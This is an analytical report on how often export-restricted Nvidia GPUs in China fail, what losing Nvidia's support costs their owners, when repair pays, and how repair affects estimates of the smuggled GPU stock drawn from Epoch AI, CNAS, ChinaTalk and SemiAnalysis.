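The evidence does not support a single failure rate for restricted GPUs in China, so the table shows three rates that cover most of the plausible range. The last column assumes that the rate stays the same as the GPUs age.

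| Case | Permanent failures a year | Main basis | GPUs that have never failed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | Titan's average over its whole life | 82% |
| Middle | 9% | GPU and HBM faults in the Llama 3 run | 62% |
| High | 30% | Repairers' estimate of two to five years | 17% |

Besides Titan's average, three other estimates support the low rate. In a simplified example, Zimmer and colleagues use a failure rate of one node a day for 9,500 newer GPUs, which is 3.8% a year. Meta's 2026 paper implies about 3% for GPU and HBM faults combined. The Llama 3 run would also give 3% if a third of its faults required a new GPU, as on Blue Waters.

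The main weakness of the 4% low case is that it may be too high. The most direct counts of permanent failures are the replacements at Blue Waters and those described at Delta, which come to less than 1% a year. A carefully run Chinese data center might do equally well. But 4% seems more reasonable for a fleet that includes used GPUs, smuggled servers that were handled roughly in transit, and poorly cooled machines.

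The middle rate of 9% treats every GPU and HBM fault in the Llama 3 run as permanent, which certainly overstates Meta's losses. It is more realistic for older GPUs that run hotter and have no support from Nvidia. IBM's figure gives a lower maximum of 7.5%, if it refers to eight-GPU servers. The 9% rate is still a judgment, because no one has measured how much worse conditions are in China or how much they affect failure rates.

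At the high rate, a GPU runs for an average of about 3.3 years before it needs repair, close to the middle of the range that Reuters' sources gave. A real fleet can come close to that rate. In the same simplified example, Titan's older GPUs fail at a rate of five nodes a day out of 9,188, or 20% a year. But those GPUs had a known defect, and no comparable defect has been found in the A100 or H100.

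The repairers' estimate may also include minor work, such as cleaning or new thermal paste, on GPUs that had not failed. A 30% failure rate is plausible for a hot, neglected server room or a bad batch, but unlikely as the average across all restricted GPUs in China.

All three cases assume a constant failure rate, which is a simplification. At 4% a year, the average GPU would last 25 years, which nobody expects. Failures usually become more common as hardware wears out, so a rate that fits a two-year-old H100 may be too low for a six-year-old one.

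## What does an operator lose without Nvidia's support, and when does repair pay?

Without Nvidia's support, an operator loses free replacements, some firmware and diagnostic software, and help from Nvidia's engineers. The GPUs still work. The main loss is from downtime, because a failed GPU may spend weeks in a workshop and can leave seven healthy ones idle in the same server. A small stock of spares avoids most of that downtime.

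Whether a repair is worth its fee depends mostly on the price of a working GPU. At mid-2025 prices, repairing an H100 made sense even with a low chance of success. The case for repairing an A100 was weaker, but grew much stronger when A100 prices rose in 2026.

### Nvidia's warning

Nvidia called unsupported use "a nonstarter, both technically and economically" in the July 2025 Reuters story. It made a similar statement to CNBC that month, adding that it provides service and support only for authorized products (*Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition*, 2025). In June 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang told shareholders that data centers built with diverted chips would fail, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026).

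Nvidia has a commercial interest in discouraging unsupported use because it sells the authorized alternative. It also has a legal and political interest, because lawmakers want to know how so many GPUs were smuggled. In June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee published a letter pressing Nvidia on its export compliance and its continuing partnership with Supermicro, after US prosecutors had indicted three people with links to the server maker. Smuggling looks like a smaller problem if smuggled GPUs are useless without support. Nvidia played down smuggling more directly in October 2026, when it called it "a drop in the bucket".

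None of this makes the warning false. But "support" covers several different things, and an owner in China can get some of them anyway.

### What is public, and what needs a contract?

| Type of support | Open to anyone | Usually needs Nvidia, a server maker or a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement GPUs | None | Warranty replacement |
| Drivers | Datacenter drivers and the CUDA programming tools | Paid enterprise software and help with it |
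| Firmware | Firmware that comes with the driver; some server makers' downloads | Many updates for eight-GPU boards |
| Diagnostics | Error logs, manuals and standard load tests | Field Diagnostic |
| Engineering help | Forums, papers and conference talks | Engineers who can investigate a new fault |

Warranty replacements are the largest loss. At an annual failure rate of 9%, the middle estimate for GPUs in China, an eight-GPU server has about three permanent failures every four years. Each time, an owner without a warranty has to pay a workshop for a repair or buy another GPU on the black market.

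Drivers are the smallest loss, because anyone can download Nvidia's datacenter drivers from its website without proof of purchase. The software most AI developers use on top of the drivers is open source. Nvidia's threat to withhold updates therefore has little force for drivers. Nvidia said in a 2026 smuggling case that diverted GPUs would get no "service, support, or updates", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. The Decoder reported a similar statement about an earlier case.

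Firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, is more of a problem. Some of it comes with the driver, including the code for the GPU System Processor, the helper processor that caused thousands of errors on the Delta supercomputer. Firmware for the eight-GPU board usually comes through the server maker, and some of them ask for a serial number or a support contract. An owner who can't get the firmware may pay to repair hardware that isn't broken. For example, some GPUs that Dell's H100 servers stopped detecting needed only new firmware. Unofficial copies probably circulate in China, but the wrong version can disable a board.

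Nvidia's public manuals cover the common errors but leave gaps. The most frequent error code on Delta's H100s was XID 136, with 70 events, and Cui and colleagues found no detailed description of it in the manual. The manual also gave little prominence to a communication error in the GPU's power management that ended 97% of the jobs it affected. Delta's staff faced the same gaps, but a customer in good standing can ask Nvidia what a code means, while an independent workshop has to work it out from experience.

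Engineering help matters most to small owners. A company like ByteDance, which has run clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, employs people who can trace a fault through the network, software and hardware, but a few investors with a rented server room probably don't. Small owners can still learn from public material, some of it from Nvidia's staff. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) gave a conference audience a checklist for running very large clusters and treated a failure every day as normal at that size.

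An operator can use its logs to find the GPUs with the most errors and take them out of service. This is one of the most useful measures available, and it doesn't require Nvidia's help. When Cui and colleagues excluded the GPUs with the most errors of each type, the average time between errors on a Delta server rose from 67 hours to 190. However, the owner of a smuggled server may be unable to return those GPUs to the seller.

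Server makers also supply fans, power supplies, CPUs and ordinary memory, but an operator in China can buy most of these elsewhere. The main exception is the large board that connects the eight GPU modules. Owners of lawfully bought A800 servers may still have a service contract that covers the rest of the machine, even if nobody will replace the GPUs.

### Do unsupported GPUs run in Chinese data centers?

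Smuggled GPUs clearly do work without Nvidia's support. The Guizhou data center that Caijing described was running at full capacity in October 2026, mostly on GPUs that must have been smuggled. Its tenant, a large internet company, probably wouldn't keep renting servers that rarely worked.

There is also evidence that restricted GPUs are in use or on order, but it is weaker evidence of how well they run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom but could not tell where they were. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, used Chinese government records to trace purchases of restricted Nvidia chips by universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. By then Chinese buyers had been without normal support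 for about three years, so they presumably knew what they were giving up.

Rental prices also count against the "economically" half of Nvidia's claim. In 2024, Chinese data centers rented out eight-A100 servers for $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which cites the Financial Times. The lower rents may partly reflect less reliable service, but they still show that a Chinese owner could offer A100s for less than an American owner with full access to Nvidia.

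This evidence is biased, because a smuggled server that never worked properly is unlikely to appear in a news story. Reuters' industry sources also said that failure rates had increased among H100s and A100s that had run continuously for years. Nvidia may therefore be right about some badly run sites, but "nonstarter" is wrong as a general claim about unsupported GPUs.

### How much computing time does a 30-day repair cost?

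If 9% of an operator's GPUs fail each year and each repair takes 30 days from failure to reinstallation, the operator is missing about 0.7% of its GPUs at any time (0.09 × 30 ÷ 365), which is a minor loss.

If each failure stops a whole eight-GPU server, the operator loses eight times as much computing, and the loss rises to about 6%. This can happen to an operator that rents out complete servers or trains models that need all eight GPUs, because it may have no use for the seven that still work.

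| Permanent failures a year | GPUs away at any time | Capacity lost if each failure idles a server |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 9% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 16% |

At the highest failure rate, the loss is less than eight times the share of GPUs away for repair, because healthy GPUs are assumed not to fail while their server is idle.

The 30 days are also an assumption. Ensei promises one to two weeks, but no Chinese workshop has published its turnaround time, and an owner may have to wait for a courier, a place in the queue and a donor card. If the whole process took 14 days, the 6% loss would fall to just under 3%.

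Many users can also keep working with seven GPUs. On Delta, about 70% of jobs on GPU servers used a single GPU, and another 27% used two to four. A university department with a similar workload would lose little more than the failed GPU. The 6% figure is more realistic for a company that trains large models or has promised complete servers to its tenant.

### How many spares does an operator need?

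An operator with a spare GPU can swap it in and return the server to service while the failed one goes to the workshop. Delta's staff worked on whole servers at a time, and letting other jobs finish, doing the maintenance and rebooting could take up to 48 hours. If every swap takes two days, the 9% failure rate reduces capacity by about 0.4% instead of 6%.

A large operator needs few spares relative to its fleet. A fleet of 1,000 GPUs with 90 failures a year has about seven GPUs away for repair on average. Failures sometimes cluster, so seven spares would often run out. If failures occur independently, 12 spares, or 1.2% of the fleet, would be enough about 96% of the time.

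An operator that cannot buy loose GPU modules can take them from its own servers. Breaking up two of the fleet's 125 servers would provide 16 spares. This is harder for a small owner, because even one spare for a single eight-GPU server adds an eighth to its GPU count. With eight servers, one spare would be enough about 92% of the time.

Spares work well only if workshops can repair a large majority of failed GPUs. If they could fix only 60%, a hypothetical figure, the 1,000-GPU fleet would permanently lose 36 GPUs a year and use up its 12 spares in four months. The calculation also fails if a whole batch develops the same defect, as happened on Titan.

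Cui and colleagues estimate that an operator needs a much larger reserve, 5% to 20%, but mostly to cover errors that a reset or reboot would clear. In the earlier version of their Delta study, they simulated a month-long training job that needed 800 GPUs at once. They assumed a 1% chance of failure per hour, apparently for each GPU, or about 88 failures per GPU a year. That is nearly a thousand times the 9% rate because it includes those errors. The job needed 160 extra GPUs if each recovery took 40 minutes, and 40 extra GPUs if it took five minutes.

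Delta was bought lawfully and presumably had normal access to replacements, so the 5% to 20% reserve doesn't result from losing Nvidia's support. An operator with a huge training job would need that reserve in Virginia as well as in Guizhou, in addition to the 1% or so for long repairs. Operators that rent out servers one at a time need a much smaller reserve.

The cost of failures is also manageable. At the 2024 rent of $6 an hour, an eight-A100 server that stands idle for 30 days loses $4,320, more than the $2,800 that the larger Shenzhen firm charges for its hardest repairs. At a 9% failure rate and that top fee, the owner would spend about $2,000 a year on repairs and lose another $3,100 in rent, together about a tenth of the $52,560 that the server would earn in a year of full use. Keeping spares would cut the lost rent to about $200 a year.

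The largest omission is the cost of replacing GPUs that the workshop can't fix. If half of all repairs failed and a replacement A100 cost $10,000, roughly the price in June 2026, replacements would take another 7% of the rent. This is only a rough estimate because it mixes prices from different years. A cost of that size would hurt a business with thin margins but is hardly prohibitive.

### When is repair cheaper than replacement?

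The owner of a dead GPU can sell it for parts and buy a working one, or try a repair first. Let W be the price of a working GPU, D the price of a dead one, F the repair fee and p the chance that the repair succeeds.

Replacing the GPU costs W − D. Trying a repair costs F, and if it fails, the owner still has to pay W − D. The expected cost of trying a repair is therefore F + (1 − p) × (W − D). This is less than the cost of replacement when:

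F < p × (W − D)

This assumes that the owner owes the fee whatever the result. Reuters did not report whether the Shenzhen firms charge for failed repairs.

A dead GPU is worth something because shops salvage chips from dead boards, as GamersNexus found. Nobody has published a price for a dead A100 or H100, so the table uses an assumed 20% of the price of a working one. The last column is F ÷ (W − D), the chance of success above which repair pays.

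| GPU and date | Working | Dead (assumed) | Repair fee | Repair pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, late 2025 | 25,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan | 10,000–20,000 yuan | 50–100% |
| A100, June 2026 | 75,000 yuan | 15,000 yuan | 10,000–20,000 yuan | 17–33% |
| H100, July 2025 | $45,000 | $9,000 | $1,400–2,800 | 4–8% |

The H100 price is the low end of the black-market range Thubron gave. At that price, even the most expensive repair would pay for itself if it worked one time in twelve. This may be one reason the two Shenzhen firms mostly fix H100s, even though H100 memory faults appear to be common and hard to repair.

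The A100 prices come from James, who cites the Financial Times. A server cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 by June 2026. The price per GPU in the table is the server price divided by an assumed eight GPUs, which is somewhat too high because the rest of the server also has value. If the servers held only four GPUs, the price per GPU would double and the chance of success needed for repair to pay would halve.

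A100 prices are also inconsistent. Thubron's range for July 2025 was $20,000 to $30,000 per GPU, more than five times the price implied by the late 2025 server figure. The sources may describe different memory sizes or conditions, or Thubron's figures may be asking prices that few buyers paid. At $20,000 per GPU, a repair at the top fee would have paid off with a success rate of about 18%. A100 repair in 2025 was therefore doubtful only if the lower price implied by the server figure is closer to what owners actually paid.

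The formula leaves out some risks. A repaired GPU may sell for less than one that has never failed, and it may break again after its short warranty ends. A botched repair can also ruin a working GPU package that would have made the card valuable as a source of parts. An owner should therefore want a higher chance of success than the minimum in the table.

Time matters too, but needing a replacement quickly doesn't rule out repair. An owner who has no spare and is losing rental income every day may do best to buy a working GPU immediately. The owner can then use the same formula to decide whether to repair the dead one and keep it as a spare.

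Diagnosis can give the owner a much better estimate of whether a repair will succeed. Before it, the owner might guess that half of all repairs work. Afterward, the owner may know that the fault is a burned-out transistor, which a workshop can probably replace, or a dead memory stack, which it probably can't. If a failed repair costs only the diagnosis fee, which is $350 at Ensei, the owner risks very little by trying, whatever the chance of success.

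### Why did A100 prices rise, and what could bring them down?

A100 server prices tripled during a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Traders told the Financial Times that supplies had shrunk since US authorities stepped up their investigations in late 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Taiwan and Malaysia, two of the usual transit points, had also tightened controls. The Standard reports that strong demand from Chinese technology companies also helped raise B300 prices.

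By December 2026 resellers in Shenzhen had no B300s in stock, and customers who wanted immediate delivery had to settle for older H200s, H100s or even A100s, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. A new US rule that limits remote access to chips abroad then pushed more customers toward rented GPUs inside China. B300 rents there rose by nearly 10% in the second half of November.

If fees stayed the same, this tripled the value of a successful repair to the owner of a broken A100. A 20,000-yuan repair that could not have been worth paying for in late 2025 would be worth it by June 2026 if one attempt in three succeeded. But workshops also know what an A100 sells for. If they tripled their fees too, they would keep the gain, and the required success rate would not change. The same crackdown may also have made donor cards more expensive.

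Repair would become less worthwhile again most quickly if cheaper legal chips became available, such as the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong. In late October an eight-GPU H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier, according to 中财网's *英伟达60万AI芯片积压香港 需求旺盛致价格暴涨* (2026). If Beijing let most of the 600,000 in, that price would probably fall sharply, and so would the price of an A100. If a working A100 then sold for 40,000 yuan and a dead one for 8,000, a 20,000-yuan repair would need to succeed 63% of the time to break even.

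Better Chinese chips would have a similar effect, but probably a slower one. 方 reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets toward domestic chips. This shift reduces demand for new Nvidia GPUs more than for old ones, because companies whose software already runs on A100s would have to adapt it to a different chip.

Electricity matters less at current prices. A server with eight A100s can draw about 6.5 kilowatts, or 0.8 kilowatts per GPU. At an assumed 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running one A100 all year costs about 4,200 yuan, which is small compared with its price of 75,000 yuan. But an H100 can do about three times as much work for less than twice the power. If A100 prices fell back to 25,000 yuan, an owner with limited power would have good reason to leave broken A100s unrepaired and use the electricity for newer GPUs.

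### Are rack-scale Blackwell systems harder to service?

Nvidia sells its Blackwell GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers and in much larger systems. The best-known large system, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack so they can work almost like a single processor. No published account describes an independent workshop repairing an NVL72, in China or elsewhere, and its design would probably make repair difficult.

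In an eight-GPU server, a technician can unbolt and replace a single GPU module. In the GB200 rack, each sliding tray holds two boards, and each board carries two GPUs and a CPU. To replace one GPU, a workshop would have to use heat to remove a large package from the board, and a mistake with the heat could ruin all three expensive processors.

Testing would also be harder. The technician has to disconnect the coolant lines without leaks and then needs liquid cooling to run the tray at full load. NVLink runs through cables at the back of the rack to separate switch trays, so fully testing the links requires a working rack or something close to it. The larger Shenzhen firm's test room was designed for servers, and Reuters did not report any liquid cooling there.

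The possible downtime is much worse. At a 9% failure rate, a rack of 72 GPUs has six or seven permanent failures a year. If each one stopped the whole rack for 30 days, the rack would be idle about 35% of the time. If the operator could remove only the faulty four-GPU tray and keep the rest running, the loss would be only about 3%. A spare tray is especially valuable because the operator can swap it in and send the faulty one away. But one spare tray for a single rack adds nearly 6% to the number of GPUs, and a smuggler would have to find it.

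Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* cites sources who said that smugglers and their clients prefer eight-GPU servers such as the HGX B200 to the GB200 NVL72, because smaller machines are easier to move secretly. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the smuggling scheme these sources described. Haslam's report of banned Blackwell racks in China in late November 2026 suggests that larger systems can get in too. But most of the smuggled Blackwell GPUs that fail in the next few years will probably be in eight-GPU servers, and repairing those is closer to what H100 repairers already do.

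## How much does repair add to the smuggled GPUs in service?

By late 2026, repair had probably returned to service between 1% and 9% of the computing capacity smuggled into China through 2025. The true figure is more likely near the bottom of that range. Nobody has measured it, so the range combines estimates of how many GPUs arrived, how often they fail and how many the workshops can fix.

The number of smuggled GPUs arriving in China is much less certain than the effect of repair. Smuggling estimates usually use H100-equivalents, which measure computing capacity relative to one H100 in 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 GPUs, but its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

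### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Every smuggled GPU has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the same total at both points.

The model's supply-side estimate starts with cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 GPUs, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that capacity: the Supermicro prosecution, and 50,000 GPUs that were apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The model then allows for diverted GPUs that never reached China, and assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that only about a quarter of smuggling has come to light.

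The estimate depends heavily on the last assumption, the share of smuggling that has come to light. In a simplified version of the calculation, taking the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases at the middle of Epoch AI's ranges reduces the list to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by the assumed share of 0.25 gives about 610,000, not far from the full model's 530,000. If the share were 0.5, the result would be half as large. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

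For the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of GPUs each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 GPUs a year. It then added GPUs that buyers import without a dealer, for a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI combined the supply-side and demand-side results, giving more weight to the supply side, and got 660,000.

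The Megaspeed case is now in dispute. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia could not find the 50,000 GPUs when it audited the company in late 2025, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If none of the 50,000 went to China, the simplified supply-side estimate falls by almost 30%.

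### Earlier estimates and newer claims

The best-known earlier estimate is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It gives a median of 140,000 smuggled GPUs for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulates smuggling by shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and by front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk.

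CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted GPUs. The advertised stock implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. This is weak evidence, because sellers can exaggerate and several may advertise the same servers.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added its own simulation for 2025 to CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled GPUs for 2024, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. It counted the 2024 GPUs as 140,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only 103,000, because it understands CNAS to have assumed that about a third of the GPUs were A100s.

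| Estimate | Period | GPUs | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

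Epoch AI also did the conversion that gives the GPU count for ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's figures for the two years do not add up exactly to its total because all three are medians of separate simulated distributions.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Later articles repeat these estimates. For example, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, which is almost certainly Epoch AI's.

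Newer claims suggest higher totals. In November 2026 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for that market. The figure is based on the firm's own database of chip production and shipments, which only subscribers can check.

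Converting gigawatts to GPUs requires an assumption about what the power figure covers. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* effectively allows one kilowatt per GPU, but a server also uses power for its CPUs, fans and network cards. An eight-H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. An eight-B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 860,000 B200s, with the computing capacity of roughly 2.1 million H100s. Both results are far above Epoch AI's median. Part of the gap may be GPUs that arrived in 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover.

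*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), later published by SemiAnalysis, provides some supporting trade data. China records servers by the country that made them, while Taiwan records them by the country it ships them to, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The report finds that China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers shipped to China. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, much too high for ordinary servers. The report values this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-GPU server, that would be about 220,000 GPUs.

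The customs category also covers ordinary servers, and some of the 2026 imports may have been licensed H200s. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of those have entered mainland China. A comparison limited to 2024 and 2025 excludes them, because the first shipped in the summer of 2026. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 per GPU, the difference would buy roughly 100,000 GPUs.

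One alleged network may have been larger still. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. The report relied on two people who know the executive. If the allegation is accurate, this network alone moved about half as many GPUs as Epoch AI estimates for the whole country, though some of those chips may already be in Epoch AI's list under another name.

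Individually documented shipments are tiny compared with the national estimates. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy only a few hundred GPUs. Nearly all of every national estimate is therefore extrapolated from larger cases that investigators know in less detail.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing, so Nvidia's phrase for smuggling, "a drop in the bucket", is fair on a global scale. But smuggling matters more to China than that phrase suggests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that only about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there.

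### Do the estimates count GPUs that have broken?

All of these estimates count arrivals, and none subtracts GPUs that have stopped working. Epoch AI counts chips and servers that smugglers physically moved into China. CNAS estimates how many chips were smuggled in during a single year. ChinaTalk says it does not deduct burned-out chips, and adds that "the jury is still out" on how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix the company's hardware.

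Epoch AI added its estimates of smuggled chips to a database of chip owners on April 30, 2026. *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) describes the database as tracking ownership rather than usage, and its totals are cumulative. An H100 that failed in 2025 and is no longer in use therefore still counts toward Chinese computing capacity.

GPU failures matter when estimating the effective stock, meaning the smuggled GPUs that work and are in use at a given time. They matter less for Epoch AI's finding that smuggled GPUs make up about a third of China's computing capacity, which would still be roughly right if legal and smuggled GPUs failed at similar rates, because both groups would shrink.

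The effective stock is smaller than the number of arrivals because some GPUs have failed and others aren't in use. The unused GPUs are in dealers' warehouses, kept as spares, or in servers that nobody has installed, and repair can't bring them into service.

### A simple model of the stock

Suppose that 100,000 smuggled GPUs are working in China and no more arrive. Every year some of them fail and will not work again unless someone repairs them. Workshops return some of these to service, so the number of working GPUs falls only by the number that nobody can fix.

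Let f be the annual failure rate and r the share of failed GPUs that workshops repair successfully. Without repair the stock shrinks at the rate f. With repair it shrinks at f × (1 − r). If N₀ GPUs are working at the start, the number still working after t years is:

N = N₀ × e^(−f(1 − r)t)

Here e is about 2.718, and the formula is exponential because failures occur throughout the year and fewer GPUs remain to fail as time passes. If 9% of GPUs fail each year and 80% of those are repaired, the stock shrinks by 1.8% a year (0.09 × 0.2). After three years, about 95,000 of the 100,000 GPUs still work.

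The 80% is an assumption. The three failure rates in the table are the low, middle and high cases for GPUs in China.

| Permanent failures a year | Working after three years, no repair | Working after three years, 80% repaired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 89,000 | 98,000 | 9,000 |
| 9% | 76,000 | 95,000 | 18,000 |
| 30% | 41,000 | 84,000 | 43,000 |

The last column uses unrounded figures. Subtracting each year's failures all at once, instead of continuously, barely changes the first two rows but lowers the 41,000 in the last row to 34,000.

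Repair can only save GPUs that fail, so the result depends heavily on the annual failure rate, f. If f is 4%, 11,000 of the 100,000 GPUs would fail within three years, and repair could save at most that many. The operators of Blue Waters replaced about 0.4% of their GPUs a year. If Chinese owners matched that rate, 99,000 would still work after three years without any repair.

The success rate matters less, at least within the range that seems realistic. The next table shows how many GPUs repair saves over three years at different values of r.

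| Permanent failures a year | 50% repaired | 80% repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 9% | 11,000 | 18,000 | 21,000 |
| 30% | 23,000 | 43,000 | 51,000 |

Raising the repair success rate from 50% to 90% roughly doubles the number of GPUs saved, while moving from the low failure rate to the high one increases it four- or fivefold. Better data on how often GPUs fail in Chinese data centers would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on the workshops' skill.

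Repairers, who know the trade best, also have the most pessimistic view of GPU reliability. They say a GPU runs for only two to five years before it needs repair. If they are right, repair is essential to keeping China's smuggled GPUs running. If the supercomputer records are a better guide, repair helps individual owners but has little effect on the total number of smuggled GPUs in service.

### What happens if repaired GPUs fail again?

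The formula assumes that a repaired GPU is as reliable as any other, which it probably isn't. Suppose a repaired GPU fails three times as often as one that has never failed, and that workshops can still fix 80% of the repeat failures. After three years:

- at 4%, about 97,000 GPUs still work, instead of 98,000
- at 9%, about 94,000, instead of 95,000
- at 30%, about 76,000, instead of 84,000

Repeat failures matter considerably at 30% but barely at the lower rates, where few GPUs have been to a workshop even once. The true loss would also be somewhat greater, because the second repair is often harder than the first. For example, a GPU that has already used most of its spare memory rows may come back with a fault that only a new package would fix.

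### Donor cards

Whether stripping donor cards for parts reduces the stock depends on where the cards come from.

A donor that had already failed is one of the GPUs that nobody repaired, so 1 − r already includes it. But the need for donors limits r. If each stripped card supplies parts for three repairs, r can be at most 75%. An 80% success rate is therefore possible only if many repairs use ordinary components from the market, or if some donors come from outside the stock.

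Stripping working GPUs for parts also reduces the stock. If workshops strip c working GPUs for every GPU that fails, the annual loss is f × (1 − r + c). Stripping one working GPU for every 20 failures would raise the annual loss at the middle failure rate from 1.8% to about 2.3%, and leave 93,000 GPUs after three years instead of 95,000. Workshops probably rarely do this at 2026 prices, because a working H100 is worth far more than the parts most repairs need.

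Workshops can also take parts from legally bought A100s and dead GPUs from abroad, which lets them repair more smuggled GPUs without using up any of the smuggled stock.

### Can the workshops keep up with the failures?

So far we have assumed in the model that every failed GPU reaches a workshop. This is doubtful because the workshops have limited capacity and also repair legal GPUs.

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's sales data, estimates that Chinese buyers lawfully acquired about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. That is about 435,000 GPUs, nearly as many as the 466,000 that smugglers delivered through 2025. If all 901,000 lawfully acquired and smuggled GPUs were still in use, about 36,000 would fail permanently each year at the low failure rate, 81,000 at the middle rate and 270,000 at the high rate.

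By comparison, the two Shenzhen firms have a stated capacity of 8,400 repairs a year, and the extrapolation to twelve firms gives 28,800 to 72,000. The table shows the share of all failed GPUs that would return to service if workshops ran at full capacity, treated legal and smuggled GPUs alike, and fixed 80% of those they accepted.

| Repair capacity a year | f = 4% | f = 9% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
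| 8,400 (the two known firms) | 19% | 8% | 2% |
| 28,800 (extrapolation) | 64% | 28% | 9% |
| 72,000 (extrapolation) | 80% | 71% | 21% |

These percentages replace r in the formula, and most are far below 80%. In the high case, where repair could save the most GPUs, even the most optimistic estimate of capacity would let repairers return only about a fifth of the failed GPUs to service. A 30% failure rate would therefore severely reduce the number of GPUs Chinese owners have in service, unless they had much more repair capacity than anyone has reported.

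Large companies' own repair teams and general electronics workshops may provide some repair capacity. Some owners will also decide that an old A100 isn't worth fixing, which leaves more capacity for H100s. But the calculation leaves out the H20, of which Chinese companies lawfully bought about 1.5 million. Most H20s should still have been within a normal three-year warranty in 2026, but if Nvidia doesn't replace them, the workshops will have far more work than they can handle.

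### Can the number of repairs reveal how many GPUs are in China?

It is tempting to run the model backward. If 9% of GPUs fail each year and all of them go to the workshops, then dividing the annual repairs by 0.09 gives the number of GPUs the workshops serve. For the two known firms:

- at 4%, 8,400 ÷ 0.04 = 210,000 GPUs
- at 9%, 8,400 ÷ 0.09 = about 93,000 GPUs
- at 30%, 8,400 ÷ 0.30 = 28,000 GPUs

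The result varies more than sevenfold before any doubt about the 8,400 comes in, and that number has several problems.

This figure is a maximum, and it includes legal GPUs. By ChinaTalk's figures, nearly half of the restricted GPUs that have reached China, excluding the H20, could have arrived legally. Legal GPUs are older on average, so they may well account for more than half of the repairs.

If the two firms worked at half capacity and half their jobs were on smuggled GPUs, they would repair 2,100 smuggled GPUs a year. At a 9% failure rate, that would imply a stock of only 23,000.

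The 23,000 figure could also be too low, because large operators may repair failed GPUs in-house or replace them with spares, and some owners throw dead GPUs away. If only one failed GPU in ten reached these two firms, the figure would be 230,000. The public evidence doesn't rule out either number.

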